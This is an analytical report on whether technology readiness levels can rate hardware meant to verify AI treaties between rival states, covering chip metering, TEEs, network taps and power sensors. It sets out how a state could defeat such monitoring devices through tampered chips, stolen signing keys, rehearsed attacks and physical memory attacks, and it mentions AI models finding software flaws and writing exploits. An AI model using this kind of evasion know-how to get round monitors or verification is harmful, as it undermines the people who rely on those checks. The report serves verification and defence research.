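# Technology readiness levels and the verification of AI treaties against state adversaries

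## The technology readiness scale and the hardware proposed for AI treaties

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a grade from 1 to 9 for how far developers have demonstrated a technology. Level 1 means that scientists have observed and reported a basic principle, and level 9 means that a finished system has worked in its real setting. NASA devised the scale for spacecraft, and armed forces, oil companies and research funders later adopted it. In the 2020s researchers began to apply it to hardware that would let one state check what another does with its artificial intelligence (AI) chips, as an AI treaty might require.

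### NASA's nine levels

People at NASA spoke of "technology readiness" in the 1960s and of readiness levels by the 1970s, according to *Contextual Role of TRLs and MRLs in Technology Management* (Fernandez, 2010), a Sandia National Laboratories report. The agency wanted the levels because its researchers and mission planners disagreed about what counted as proof that a technology was ready, and a project that relied on an unready part risked overruns, delay or cancellation. Sadin gave this as the motive in 1989, when the scale first appeared outside NASA, with seven levels, according to *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015). With numbered levels, a research team and a project team could agree in advance on what the researchers would hand over.

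The nine-level version followed in *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), which gave the first detailed description of each level. The paper presents the scale as a way to assess how mature a particular technology is and to compare maturity between different types of technology. The examples in the table come from the paper.

| TRL | What the developers have done | Setting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
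| 1 | Observed and reported basic principles | Scientific research | Measuring how a new fiber's strength varies with temperature |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application | On paper | Proposing thin-film devices that use a new superconductor |
| 3 | Proved the critical function by analysis and experiment | Laboratory | Bringing slush hydrogen to the state a new rocket fuel needs |
| 4 | Made the basic components work together | Laboratory | Running new flight-control logic on a bench with simulated inputs |
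| 5 | Tested components with realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment | Running a solar array in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype of the system | Relevant environment | Flying a scaled-down radiator on the Space Shuttle |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype at or near full scale | Operational environment | Driving the Mars Pathfinder rover, as a trial for later small rovers |
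| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it by test | Ground or space | Loading and testing a new control algorithm on the Hubble telescope |
| 9 | Operated the actual system successfully on a mission | Operational environment | Fixing the small faults that appear in the first month or so after launch |

A technology's readiness level depends partly on where it is tested. In a laboratory environment, engineers may wire together whatever parts they have and feed them simulated inputs. A relevant environment reproduces the important stresses of the real setting, and it can be artificial. Mankins accepts a vacuum chamber with lamps for the solar array. He requires a test in space for the radiator, which sheds heat through a spray of liquid droplets, because whether it works depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together. Anyone applying the scale therefore has to decide first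 which stresses matter for the technology. US military guidance gives more detail on what a test environment must contain.

An operational environment is the real setting where the finished system will work. For Mankins, that meant space. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a later set of definitions, widened it to "ground or space", and the National Academies' *Criteria for Technology Readiness Levels* give a test aircraft as an example. Under those criteria, a prototype can reach TRL 6 in a simulated operational environment, but TRL 7 requires a real one.

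Assessors usually grade components, but rarely all of them. Under the US Department of Defense definition that Fernandez quotes, a technology element is critical if the system depends on it to meet operational requirements and if the element or its application is new, or novel in an area that poses major technological risk. An ordinary bolt meets only the first condition, so it does not qualify. Some organisations review every component instead, which takes far more effort.

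For each element on the list, the assessor compares the test record with the definitions and assigns the highest level whose requirements the record meets. The record has to show what the developers tested, how close it was to its final form, where they tested it and whether it worked. For TRL 8, the National Research Council's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* (2008) requires a final product that has passed test and analysis for its intended operational environment, debugged software, complete manuals, and documented test results that confirm the analytical predictions.

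A system should rate no higher than its lowest component, so a satellite with eight critical elements at TRL 8 and one at TRL 4 is at TRL 4. Levels can also fall. Mankins writes that a new engine for an existing launch vehicle starts again at whatever level its own tests support, rather than inheriting the old engine's TRL 9. Assigning a level still requires judgement. When Olechowski and her colleagues interviewed staff at seven organisations that used or were adopting the scale, they recorded 15 difficulties, including the subjectivity of assessments.

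### Checking AI chips under a treaty

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. The party under examination is called the prover, and the party that checks its claims is the verifier. In a treaty between two rival states, each would probably play both roles. Such a treaty might cap the computing power used to train a single AI model, or require safety tests before a powerful model is widely used.

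Most proposals check such rules through compute verification, which means checking what AI chips are used for. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. The prover declares its chips and the work they do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the verifier two tasks, to confirm that the declared work is genuine and allowed, and to confirm that no large undeclared work is going on in known or hidden data centres. It arranges the available tools in six layers, three technical and three that rely on people.

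On-chip mechanisms are verification functions inside the AI chip. In usage metering, for example, a circuit subtracts each computation from an allowance, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design with 10,000 security blocks of under 40,000 transistors each, which together would take up less than 1% of an NVIDIA H100 chip. In another approach, the chip uses a secret key to sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a given model.

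A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's owner and report accurately what it is running. Chip companies already sell this feature as confidential computing. Two states could agree on a test program and run it on the prover's model inside a TEE, so that the verifier sees only the result. Harack (2026) reports in *AI Verification* that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange of this kind, in which each side kept its data private.

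Network taps are separate devices that record data passing between AI chips, or between a data centre and the outside world, for later checking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) places taps on every line that enters or leaves the data centre. The taps send the verifier only hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change, and the prover keeps the data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the prover must submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges expose at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so 3,200 challenges catch misreporting of 0.1% about 96% of the time. Optical splitters let the prover watch what goes to the verifier, and neither side has to trust the other's processors. Taps placed there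 make it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work, but they do not directly stop the work.

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The verifier compares the readings with what the declared work should produce. In the latest test, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one AI chip and fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work only. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who adapts the way training is disguised to evade it.

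Inspections need the least new technology. Inspectors visit declared data centres, check a random sample of chips against a registry and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this technically feasible immediately but politically difficult because of the access it requires. Inspections are also the most popular idea. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight treaty proposals. According to their table, seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include on-chip mechanisms. The same four include off-chip devices.

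Nearly all this equipment would sit on the prover's premises, so designers add protection against interference. Interference with a tamper-evident device leaves traces that an inspector can find. A tamper-proof device prevents interference or disables itself when someone tries it. One proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts an AI chip and a secure supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that all parties could trust such devices only if the designs were fully open source and auditable and the devices could withstand tampering even by states.

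### When the whole state is the adversary

A company that rents chips from a cloud firm may use confidential computing to stop the firm from reading its data. In doing so, it trusts the chip's designer but not the cloud firm. A treaty changes which parties can be trusted. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that when the purpose is to monitor what chips do, their own users may be the attackers.

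Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine those attackers as the most advanced states, which have physical access to the chips and may spend billions of dollars to get around the checks. They argue that mechanisms should make a violation by such a state several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They acknowledge that weaker measures may still be useful in combination.

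In the hardest case, the government and all of its companies act together and give the verifier the same account. Its chip designers can add a hidden function to a circuit, or hand over the secret keys with which chips sign their reports. Its factories can make a chip that differs from the published design. Cankaya and colleagues, drawing on a survey by Ilhan and others, mention changing the silicon's chemical doping and swapping one piece of silicon for another inside the package, neither of which a software update can repair. The cloud firms control the building, the power and the network, and can open a server whenever they want. The users can disguise a forbidden training run as permitted work.

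Few states could do all of this today. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, so most governments would have to tamper with chips after delivery. But Baker and colleagues count untrusted designers and manufacturers among the main obstacles to on-chip verification, especially between the United States and China, along with untrusted operators.

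The prover also fears that a tap or sensor from a rival power could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. The secrets at risk include trade secrets and perhaps military ones. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet one common design, keep it as simple as possible and limit what the devices can transmit.

### Why funders and negotiators want a rating

Experts disagree widely about when hardware could verify AI treaties between states. The UN board reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to "total impossibility". Ansari complains that policy papers describe all mechanisms at the same level of abstraction, although some are in daily use and others lack a working prototype. For example, operators already meter the electricity of whole data centres. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take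 between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

Large funders in other fields already tie money to TRLs. The US Department of Defense expects technologies to reach TRL 4, 6 and 7 at three successive milestones of a weapons programme, and the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme used the scale to decide eligibility. There is some evidence that this helps. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 defence programmes. Those whose technologies had reached TRL 7 when system development began finished practically on time and on budget, while the rest saw development costs grow by 32% on average and ran 20 months late. The comparison cannot prove that waiting for maturity caused the difference, since the more ambitious programmes may have begun with less mature technology and been harder to finish anyway.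 Still, it explains why a funder of verification research would ask for a TRL. Baker and colleagues suggest government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA as possible funders.

Negotiators need to know which checks they can write into a treaty now and which they can only plan for. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons even then. Better methods can change what states are able to negotiate. For example, new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible.

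*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on AI models already in use, describes readiness in everyday terms, as whether people can deploy something today, soon, only after research, or not at all. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms into similar categories and tied those categories to NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs). TRL 7 to 9 became "currently deployable", 4 to 6 "near-term", 2 and 3 "requires R&D", and 1 "speculative".

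## Why a high readiness level does not show resistance to a state

Under Ansari's mapping, a mechanism at TRL 7 or above counts as deployable now. That is fair for a spacecraft part, because engineers have tested it under the conditions that could make it fail in service. But a verification device has to work under a government that may want it to give false answers, and a high level is weak evidence of how it will perform under those conditions, for six reasons. Computer security researchers made some of these points long before anyone proposed AI treaties, and the others are inferences from what the levels measure.

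### An adversary chooses the input

An adversary studies a device's design and attacks its weakest point, while heat and vibration act on the device regardless of where it is weak. A solar array gets the same sunlight whether its wiring is sound or has a flaw at one joint. *Programming Satan’s Computer*, a 1995 paper by Anderson and Needham, is about the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other. It contrasts reliability engineers, who program "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong by chance, with security engineers, who program Satan's, where the answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier also distinguishes random faults from an intelligent opponent who wants the system to fail.

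Anderson and Needham's cases include a prepaid electricity meter that ran on tokens bought in a shop. The designers protected the amount of money stored on each token but not the tariff code. Fraudsters made tokens with a price of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost forever. Tests for resistance to heat, damp and wear would not have exposed this flaw.

Applying the contrast to readiness levels is an inference. Assessors test a technology against the stresses they choose to reproduce, while an adversary looks for one they left out. Assessors may include attackers among those stresses, but then have to decide which attackers. Ansari gives the example of software that detects AI training from power use and network traffic. It has identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, in data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically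 tested it on users who disguise their training as something else.

Suppose engineers put a network tap through *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3,000 trials, that probability is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the random failure rate is below about 0.1%, provided the trials resemble the inputs the tap will receive in use.

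Now suppose that one possible input in a billion makes the tap record a false hash. The chance that 3,000 random trials include that input is about three in a million, and the engineers would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance of hitting it. The flaw hardly matters in ordinary service, because a tap that handles a million random inputs a day would meet the bad input about once in three years. But an attacker who knows the input can send it every time, so the failure rate under attack is 100%. The attacker can search for it on another copy of the tap. At 1,000 random guesses a second, a billion guesses take less than twelve days, and an attacker who can read the design should need far fewer guesses.

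A flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, followed this pattern. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and numbers them. Its record of which slice owns which part of the frame can hold only 65,536 different numbers, and programmers had reserved the last one to mean "no slice". Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, but a frame built with 65,536 of them makes the program write data outside its allotted memory. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model found the flaw after human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed it for 16 years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing*, such tools had run the faulty line of code five million times. If those had been independent random trials, they would have supported a failure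 rate below one in a million. The flaw illustrates what testing can miss, though Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working attack.

The defender's odds are worse in a large system with many flaws. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* describes a hypothetical operating system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing on average to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug in the first year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take 100 million hours, but the attacker has the advantage either way.) If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs about a hundred helpers to find one in a year, which is still far less effort than the defender's.

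Anderson also suggests making the security-critical part so small that testers can find all its bugs. Some designers of verification hardware are trying this. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about a system for rival states, proposes network taps with logic that nobody can reprogram and that does little more than hash the traffic. The bug-counting argument therefore applies more strongly to a modern processor than to such a tap.

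### Evidence that expires or never appears

Each successful test or year of service adds to the evidence for a technology's readiness level, and the level falls only when developers change the design or put it to a new use, as with Mankins's rocket engine. Evidence that a device is secure, however, can lose its value even when the device hasn't changed, because someone thinks of a new attack.

Anderson and Needham give two examples, both exchanges of only three messages. In 1982 Denning and Sacco published a method for one computer to send another a secret key. The signed message containing the key did not name its recipient, so the recipient could pass it on to a third party and pose as the original sender. Nobody noticed this for twelve years. Needham himself had helped design the other exchange, and seventeen years passed before Lowe showed that someone in the middle could impersonate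 one side to the other. Small designs are easier to check, but experts had studied these for years without finding the flaws.

*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) states that a security claim holds for a given system and a given model of the attacker, and only for a limited time. Attackers' tools also improve. Carlini and colleagues had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to write working attacks from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment on the same browser code with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In another search, a thousand runs costing less than $20,000 in total found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that an attacker could use to crash machines remotely. Defenders can run the same searches, and Carlini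 and colleagues expect them to benefit more than attackers in the long run.

We again infer that a device can keep its TRL 9 rating after a new attack defeats its security. The rating records what developers have demonstrated, and the attack does not change that.

Long service may also be weaker evidence than it first appears. TRL 9 is based on successful operation, which engineers can observe in a spacecraft. But if a prover cheats and defeats the verification device, the verifier receives the same reports as it would from a prover that complies.

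Years without an alarm are evidence that a state is complying only if the device could have detected cheating. Suppose that a device would catch a cheating state in any one year with probability *d*. After *n* years without an alarm, the odds that the state has been cheating throughout are (1 − *d*)^*n* times what they were at the start. If *d* is one half, ten years without an alarm cut the odds about a thousandfold. If *d* is zero, because the state has an attack that the device cannot detect, the odds do not change. The verifier therefore has to know *d* before it can interpret the record, and it cannot learn *d* from the record itself.

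No source makes this argument about TRL 9 directly, but security researchers have reached a related, broader result. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) concludes that nobody can prove a system secure. It summarises a 2015 paper by Cormac Herley, who showed that no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure. Herley's result applies to every kind of security evidence, including attacks by hired experts. But hired experts know when they have cheated, so they can count how often the device missed it, which is not possible in ordinary operation.

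### A device in the prover's hands

Readiness assessors normally assume that the device they test is the one that will go into service. Under an AI treaty, the prover owns and operates the hardware, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* states. The prover may also have built or supplied it.

A prover that makes the chips could hand over clean ones for testing and install altered ones in its data centres. The test results would then presumably be accurate only for the clean chips. Inspecting the chips offers limited help. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft quotes a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no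 vulnerabilities.

How easily a prover can tamper with chips also depends on how it got them. Ansari argues that even a state with specialist laboratories could not afford to open and edit thousands of chips one by one. A hidden function added during design, manufacture or packaging, however, would be in every chip in a production run. A prover that only buys foreign chips therefore has a harder task than one whose own companies make them, and a readiness level does not distinguish between the two.

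The same draft points out that a state could also build a copy of the verification equipment, rehearse attacks on it in secret, and use only those that worked reliably. We can infer a problem for the readiness scale from this, because engineers learn from the small faults and near misses in an ordinary test record. When an attacker rehearses elsewhere, engineers don't see the failed attempts, and the field record may hold no warning before the first successful attack.

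Pay television is a small-scale precedent. Subscribers had the decoder and its smartcard at home, where they could take both apart. Anderson and Needham describe a case in which someone obtained a secret key, possibly by probing the circuits of a single card. The key could be used to reactivate other cards that the broadcaster had switched off. Attacks of this general kind cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

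A state that finds a working attack also has good reason to keep it secret. Anderson made this point in 2001 about an intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in widely used software. The agency could report the flaw to protect its own citizens, or stay silent and use it to spy on everyone else. The absence of published attacks on a device is therefore poor evidence that no state has found one.

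Designers cannot easily prevent rehearsal. The open designs that the FlexHEG proposal calls for would also let the prover build an accurate copy to practise on. But the prover cannot practise against random choices that the verifier has not yet made, such as which hashes to challenge. In the field, it must also get past every layer of defence at once, on every attempt. Even a well-rehearsed attack carries some risk of exposure, which may deter a covert adversary.

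### Sound parts in a weak system

A system's readiness level can be no higher than that of its least mature component. But an attacker looks for the least resistant component, which may be a different one, such as an old, ordinary part that nobody thought to grade.

Parts that work well separately can also fail in combination. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to serve customers at night, when its central computers were busy. It encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, so that the machine could check the PIN by itself. A thief with a card encoder replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. The encryption, the card and the cash machine all worked as intended, but nothing tied the PIN to the account.

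Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which most real security failures came from mistakes in design and management, and attackers rarely broke the encryption itself. These findings directly support the claim that a system can be unsound even when its parts are sound. They also suggest that high readiness levels for components do not show that the whole system is secure, but this is an inference, and it is weaker at the top of the scale, where developers test a whole system.

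The readiness levels of individual components can also understate the security of the whole regime. If a prover had to defeat all six layers that Baker and colleagues describe, the regime could be more secure than any one device in it.

### A commercial TEE at the top of the scale

TEEs show how a device can reach a high readiness level with a threat model that does not suit a treaty. They are widely used. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the US think tank CNAS, notes that AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA all sell chips with many of the security features that AI governance would need. Google already uses such features to check remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists Microsoft's Azure Confidential VMs and Google Cloud Confidential Computing among the products on sale. These products appear to meet the definition of TRL 9 for protecting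 a cloud customer's data.

CNAS also warns that commercial versions typically lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The omission is deliberate. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that the customer does not trust the cloud company as the operator of the software that runs the virtual machines, but does trust it, as the host of the hardware, not to attack the chips. That trust is reasonable when the host is a cloud company with a business to lose, but under a treaty the host is the prover, so the verifier cannot assume the same.

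Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists six assumptions behind current TEEs:

1. The chip's design is secure.
2. The factory followed the design.
3. Nobody learned the chip's root secret during manufacture.
4. Nobody with physical access can extract that secret cheaply afterwards.
5. Computations do not leak data, for example through power use.
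6. Nobody can forge the chip's reports.

A prover that owns the machine threatens the last three. A prover that also designs and makes the chip threatens all six.

The table applies the six reasons to a commercial TEE under a treaty.

| Reason | What it means for the TEE | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary picks the weakest point | The owner can attack the hardware physically, which the threat model leaves out | Stated by CNAS and *AMD SEV-SNP* |
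| One new attack can undo years of evidence | Researchers disclosed practical physical attacks in 2025, when the products were already in wide use | The attacks are on record; the effect on the level is inferred |
| Undetected cheating looks like compliance | A report signed with a stolen key looks genuine | Inferred from the assumptions in Bellemare |
| The prover may own or supply the device | The prover runs the machine and may have made the chip | The need to trust both host and maker is stated by Bellemare; the treaty case is inferred |
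| A state can rehearse on copies | The prover can practise on other processors of the same model | Inferred from the general point about copies |
| A system fails at its weakest link | The 2025 attackers went in through the memory slots, an ordinary part | The route is on record; the link to component levels is inferred |

*TEE Anchor* (2026), which describes the 2025 attacks, adds that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way. That reassures a cloud customer, but under a treaty the prover would normally employ the guards. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a TEE's own reports contain no evidence that the site prevents physical attacks. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) proposes extending the reports to show whether the machine is in a trusted cloud data centre. For a treaty, someone other than the prover would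 have to vouch for the data centre.

Commercial success may even have reduced resistance. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, TEEs have tended to give up protection against physical attack so that they hardly slow a computer down. *TEE Anchor* gives the example of an earlier consumer version of Intel's technology, which resisted the type of attack disclosed in 2025 because it encrypted the same data differently each time it wrote them to memory. Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. The current server versions, which have spread through data centres, turn the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, a weakness that both 2025 attacks exploited.

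Careful assessors do take the attacker into account. Ansari rates remote reports from a chip as "near-term" (TRL 4 to 6) when they are built on commercial TEEs, but rates versions that could withstand a state with physical access as "requires R&D" (TRL 2 to 3). *Beyond Training* similarly qualifies its own ratings. The mechanisms it calls currently deployable are ready for use by a cooperative company whose users have low to medium skill. A funder who sees only "TRL 9" or "currently deployable" does not learn about these conditions or which attackers a mechanism does not protect against. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists robust protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

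### What a level still shows

A readiness level is still useful to a treaty negotiator. A low level is a strong reason not to rely on a device soon, since inspectors cannot install it and experts cannot try to break it until someone has built it. Ansari cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip metering, for example. A high level shows that the device exists and works when nobody interferes with it.

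Ordinary reliability also makes cheating harder to hide. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that when a hash fails to match its data, the verifier cannot tell immediately whether the prover cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software made a mistake. If a system makes a million checks a day and one in a million fails by chance, the verifier gets about one false alarm a day, and the prover can pass off a deliberate mismatch as another malfunction. If only one check in a billion fails by chance, false alarms come about once every three years, and the verifier can investigate every one. Developers can measure this failure rate with the kind of testing that counts toward a higher readiness level, but to support a rate below one in a million at 95% confidence, they need about three million trials without a failure, far more than 3,000.

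## Keeping the standard scale and putting attackers in the test

A defender of the standard scale can accept these objections and still keep the nine levels. From TRL 7 upward, the definitions call for tests in the operational environment. If a treaty device will operate in a building owned by a hostile state, that state is part of the device's environment, as vacuum is part of a satellite's. An assessor who gives TRL 7 to a device that nobody has attacked has therefore misapplied the scale, and the remedy is a test that includes attacks. Keeping the scale also means that funders would not have to learn a new one.

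### What US defence guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment (TRA) Deskbook* (2009), a guide for teams that assess weapons and military computer systems, supports much of this argument. It defines a relevant environment as "a set of stressing conditions, representative of the full spectrum of intended operational employments". One or a few demonstrations under the most favourable conditions are not enough. The environment may include hostile conditions, such as jamming and enemy fire. For computer systems, assessors must consider the types of attack, how sophisticated an attacker would need to be and what a successful attack would do.

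The Deskbook's worked examples show that a change of setting can lower a technology's rating. The military had tried an eyepiece display with vehicle commanders and helicopter pilots, but the Deskbook rates it no higher than TRL 6 for infantry, who would use it under different conditions. Radio tags for tracking supplies are rated TRL 5 or lower, although large retailers were already adopting them, because the military had no experience with them in its own systems yet. NASA's handbook is stricter still. According to Olechowski and colleagues, it reserves TRL 9 for a component that has worked in an identical configuration and environment. By the same reasoning, a TEE with years of service in commercial clouds would no longer be at TRL 9 if it were moved to a data centre that the prover runs.

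The Deskbook's most demanding passage is about software that provides security. Its example is a system that verifies people's identity before they can use military computer services. Developers must take the adversary into account at every level above TRL 3. At TRL 6 they must show that the design works and explain why it would perform well enough against an intelligent attacker. At TRL 7 they must demonstrate the system in an environment that contains such an attacker, much as engineers test a vehicle's armour by firing at it. The requirements are lighter for a medical supply system, which is not meant to defeat attackers. Its developers need only show how it works with the systems that protect it and what would happen if that protection failed. A network tap is closer to the identity system, because a tap that cannot resist interference is useless to a verifier.

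The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) replaced the Deskbook and mentions cybersecurity more often. In its table of software levels, relevant and operational environments now include "cyber-contested" ones. Tests for TRL 6 should include cybersecurity checks, and at TRL 7 developers measure cybersecurity against the system's requirements. The hardware table has no equivalent additions. A tap whose logic cannot be reprogrammed would probably count as hardware, so its assessors would find the questions about threats and tampering only in an appendix that applies to both hardware and software.

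The 2023 Guidebook also leaves the identity example and the instructions for adversarial tests out of its section on assessing software. (It is no longer the newest edition, since MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) links to one from February 2025.) The Department has separate guidance on cyber testing and published a third version in June 2025, according to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre. A programme may therefore still face a serious attack test, but under different rules from those that set its readiness level. The Department took a similar approach to its separate scale for manufacturing readiness, keeping the levels and adding a four-page appendix on cyber threats to factories, according to MxD's *‘Critical’ Cyber Criteria Added to Manufacturing Readiness Levels*.

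One general rule in both editions is a problem for the defence of the standard scale. TRLs "are not a measure of design validity", and the Deskbook tells assessors to assume that the design is adequate for its functions. This works when another team checks the design. But the prepaid electricity meter and the night-time cash machine both failed because of design flaws, which an assessor who made that assumption would have missed. The Deskbook is also inconsistent, because its adversarial test for security software does examine the design. Anyone who keeps the standard scale for treaty devices would have to drop the general assumption that the design is adequate.

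### How assessors use the scale in practice

There is good evidence that people use the scale carelessly. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed people at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. Of the 15 challenges they recorded, seven came from the complexity of the systems, six from planning and review, and two from the validity of the ratings.

Several of the 15 would matter for a treaty device. The definitions require a "demonstration" but don't specify whether that means an ordinary test or a worst-case one, or what to do when a technology passes some tests and fails others. A risk manager at Bombardier described reviews of aircraft parts in which one person asked for a specific test and another thought a simulation was enough. Reviewers of a network tap could easily disagree in the same way about whether the demonstration has to include an attack.

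Assessors also tend to neglect the connections between parts. A consultant in the oil and gas industry said that teams typically rate each component without considering its interfaces. A technology manager at BP blamed poor management of interfaces for many of the big mistakes of the past 18 years. An attacker would look closely at these connections, such as the cable between a tap and the device that stores its hashes.

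None of the 15 challenges is about a deliberate attacker, although one of the companies interviewed, Raytheon, is a defence company. This is only weak evidence that assessors ignore attackers, because the interviews covered readiness levels in general and most of the companies make civilian products.

The people who know a technology best often rate it themselves. An engineering manager at John Deere said that whoever favours a technology will "inevitably" rate it higher than everyone else does. The 2023 Guidebook warns that contractors can be too optimistic when they want funding. The bias could be worse in a treaty, because a state that secretly knew how to defeat a device would have a reason to argue for a high rating, so that the treaty would rely on that device.

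Better procedures would remove some of these faults. Thompson, Frankford and colleagues (2022), in *Technology Maturity Assessment Process Recommendations Version 1.0*, found that the US Air Force Research Laboratory had no systematic way of assessing its technologies and no documented verification of its ratings, and they proposed a standard process. But it is unclear how much formal assessment helps. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study by Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi that found no significant correlation between formal assessment and either the quality of the system or the performance of the programme. Even at NASA, staff were still debating whether one immature replacement part lowers the level of a whole vehicle. The defence therefore depends on treaty assessors taking more care than experienced users have usually managed.

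### A wider readiness test for military AI

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose additions to the scale for AI in combat systems. They argue that an AI model could reach TRL 7 and still fail when it meets inputs unlike its training data. Their framework keeps the idea of staged development and adds five criteria:

- Alignment: the system does what its commanders intend and stays within their rules.
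- Justified confidence: test results give good grounds for trusting it, including under stress.
- Governance: someone is accountable for the system, monitors it and can shut it down.
- Data readiness: its training and test data match the conditions of use.
- Human readiness: its operators know how to use it and when to doubt it.

A system must do well enough on all five criteria to reach the equivalent of TRL 9. Commanders could still field a system that fell short if the need was urgent, but they would know about the shortfall.

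In their abstract, Browne and Bailey describe the framework's feasibility as demonstrated, but their demonstration is an argument that tools for each criterion already exist, such as simulators, statistics on training data and records of operator training. They do not rate an actual system, and they leave most of the pass marks open. One of the five criteria later gained an official counterpart when the Defense Department adopted a standard for human readiness, as its research and engineering office announced in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025).

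Under the framework, testers should try to make the system misbehave, feed it inputs designed to confuse it and consider whether someone has poisoned its data. But Browne and Bailey treat attack as one hard condition alongside others such as fog and darkness, and do not specify an attacker's skill, budget or access. They also assume that the system's owner wants it to work, an assumption that fails under a treaty. The governance criterion is more useful to a verifier because it calls for monitoring after deployment and a new assessment when a new kind of failure appears. A published attack on a network tap could therefore trigger a review of the tap's rating.

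### A network tap at four levels

The table applies the Deskbook's rules for security software to a network tap that hashes the data leaving a data centre. The wording in the last column is inferred from those rules and does not come from an official scale.

| TRL | Ordinary test | Test with attackers included |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The tap's main parts hash realistic traffic at full speed on a test bench | Attackers with the full design and spare copies send crafted traffic and tamper with the parts. The hashes stay correct, or the tampering leaves traces |
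| 6 | A near-final prototype works in a mock data centre | Attackers control the mock data centre, including its power, cables and servers, and fail to get undeclared data out unnoticed |
| 7 | A full prototype works in a real data centre | Attackers play the owner of a real data centre, with help from its staff and suppliers. Inspectors make their normal checks without knowing when the cheating will happen |
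| 9 | The finished taps work in treaty service | The finished taps work in treaty service, and inspectors also catch a required share of violations that attackers stage during normal operation |

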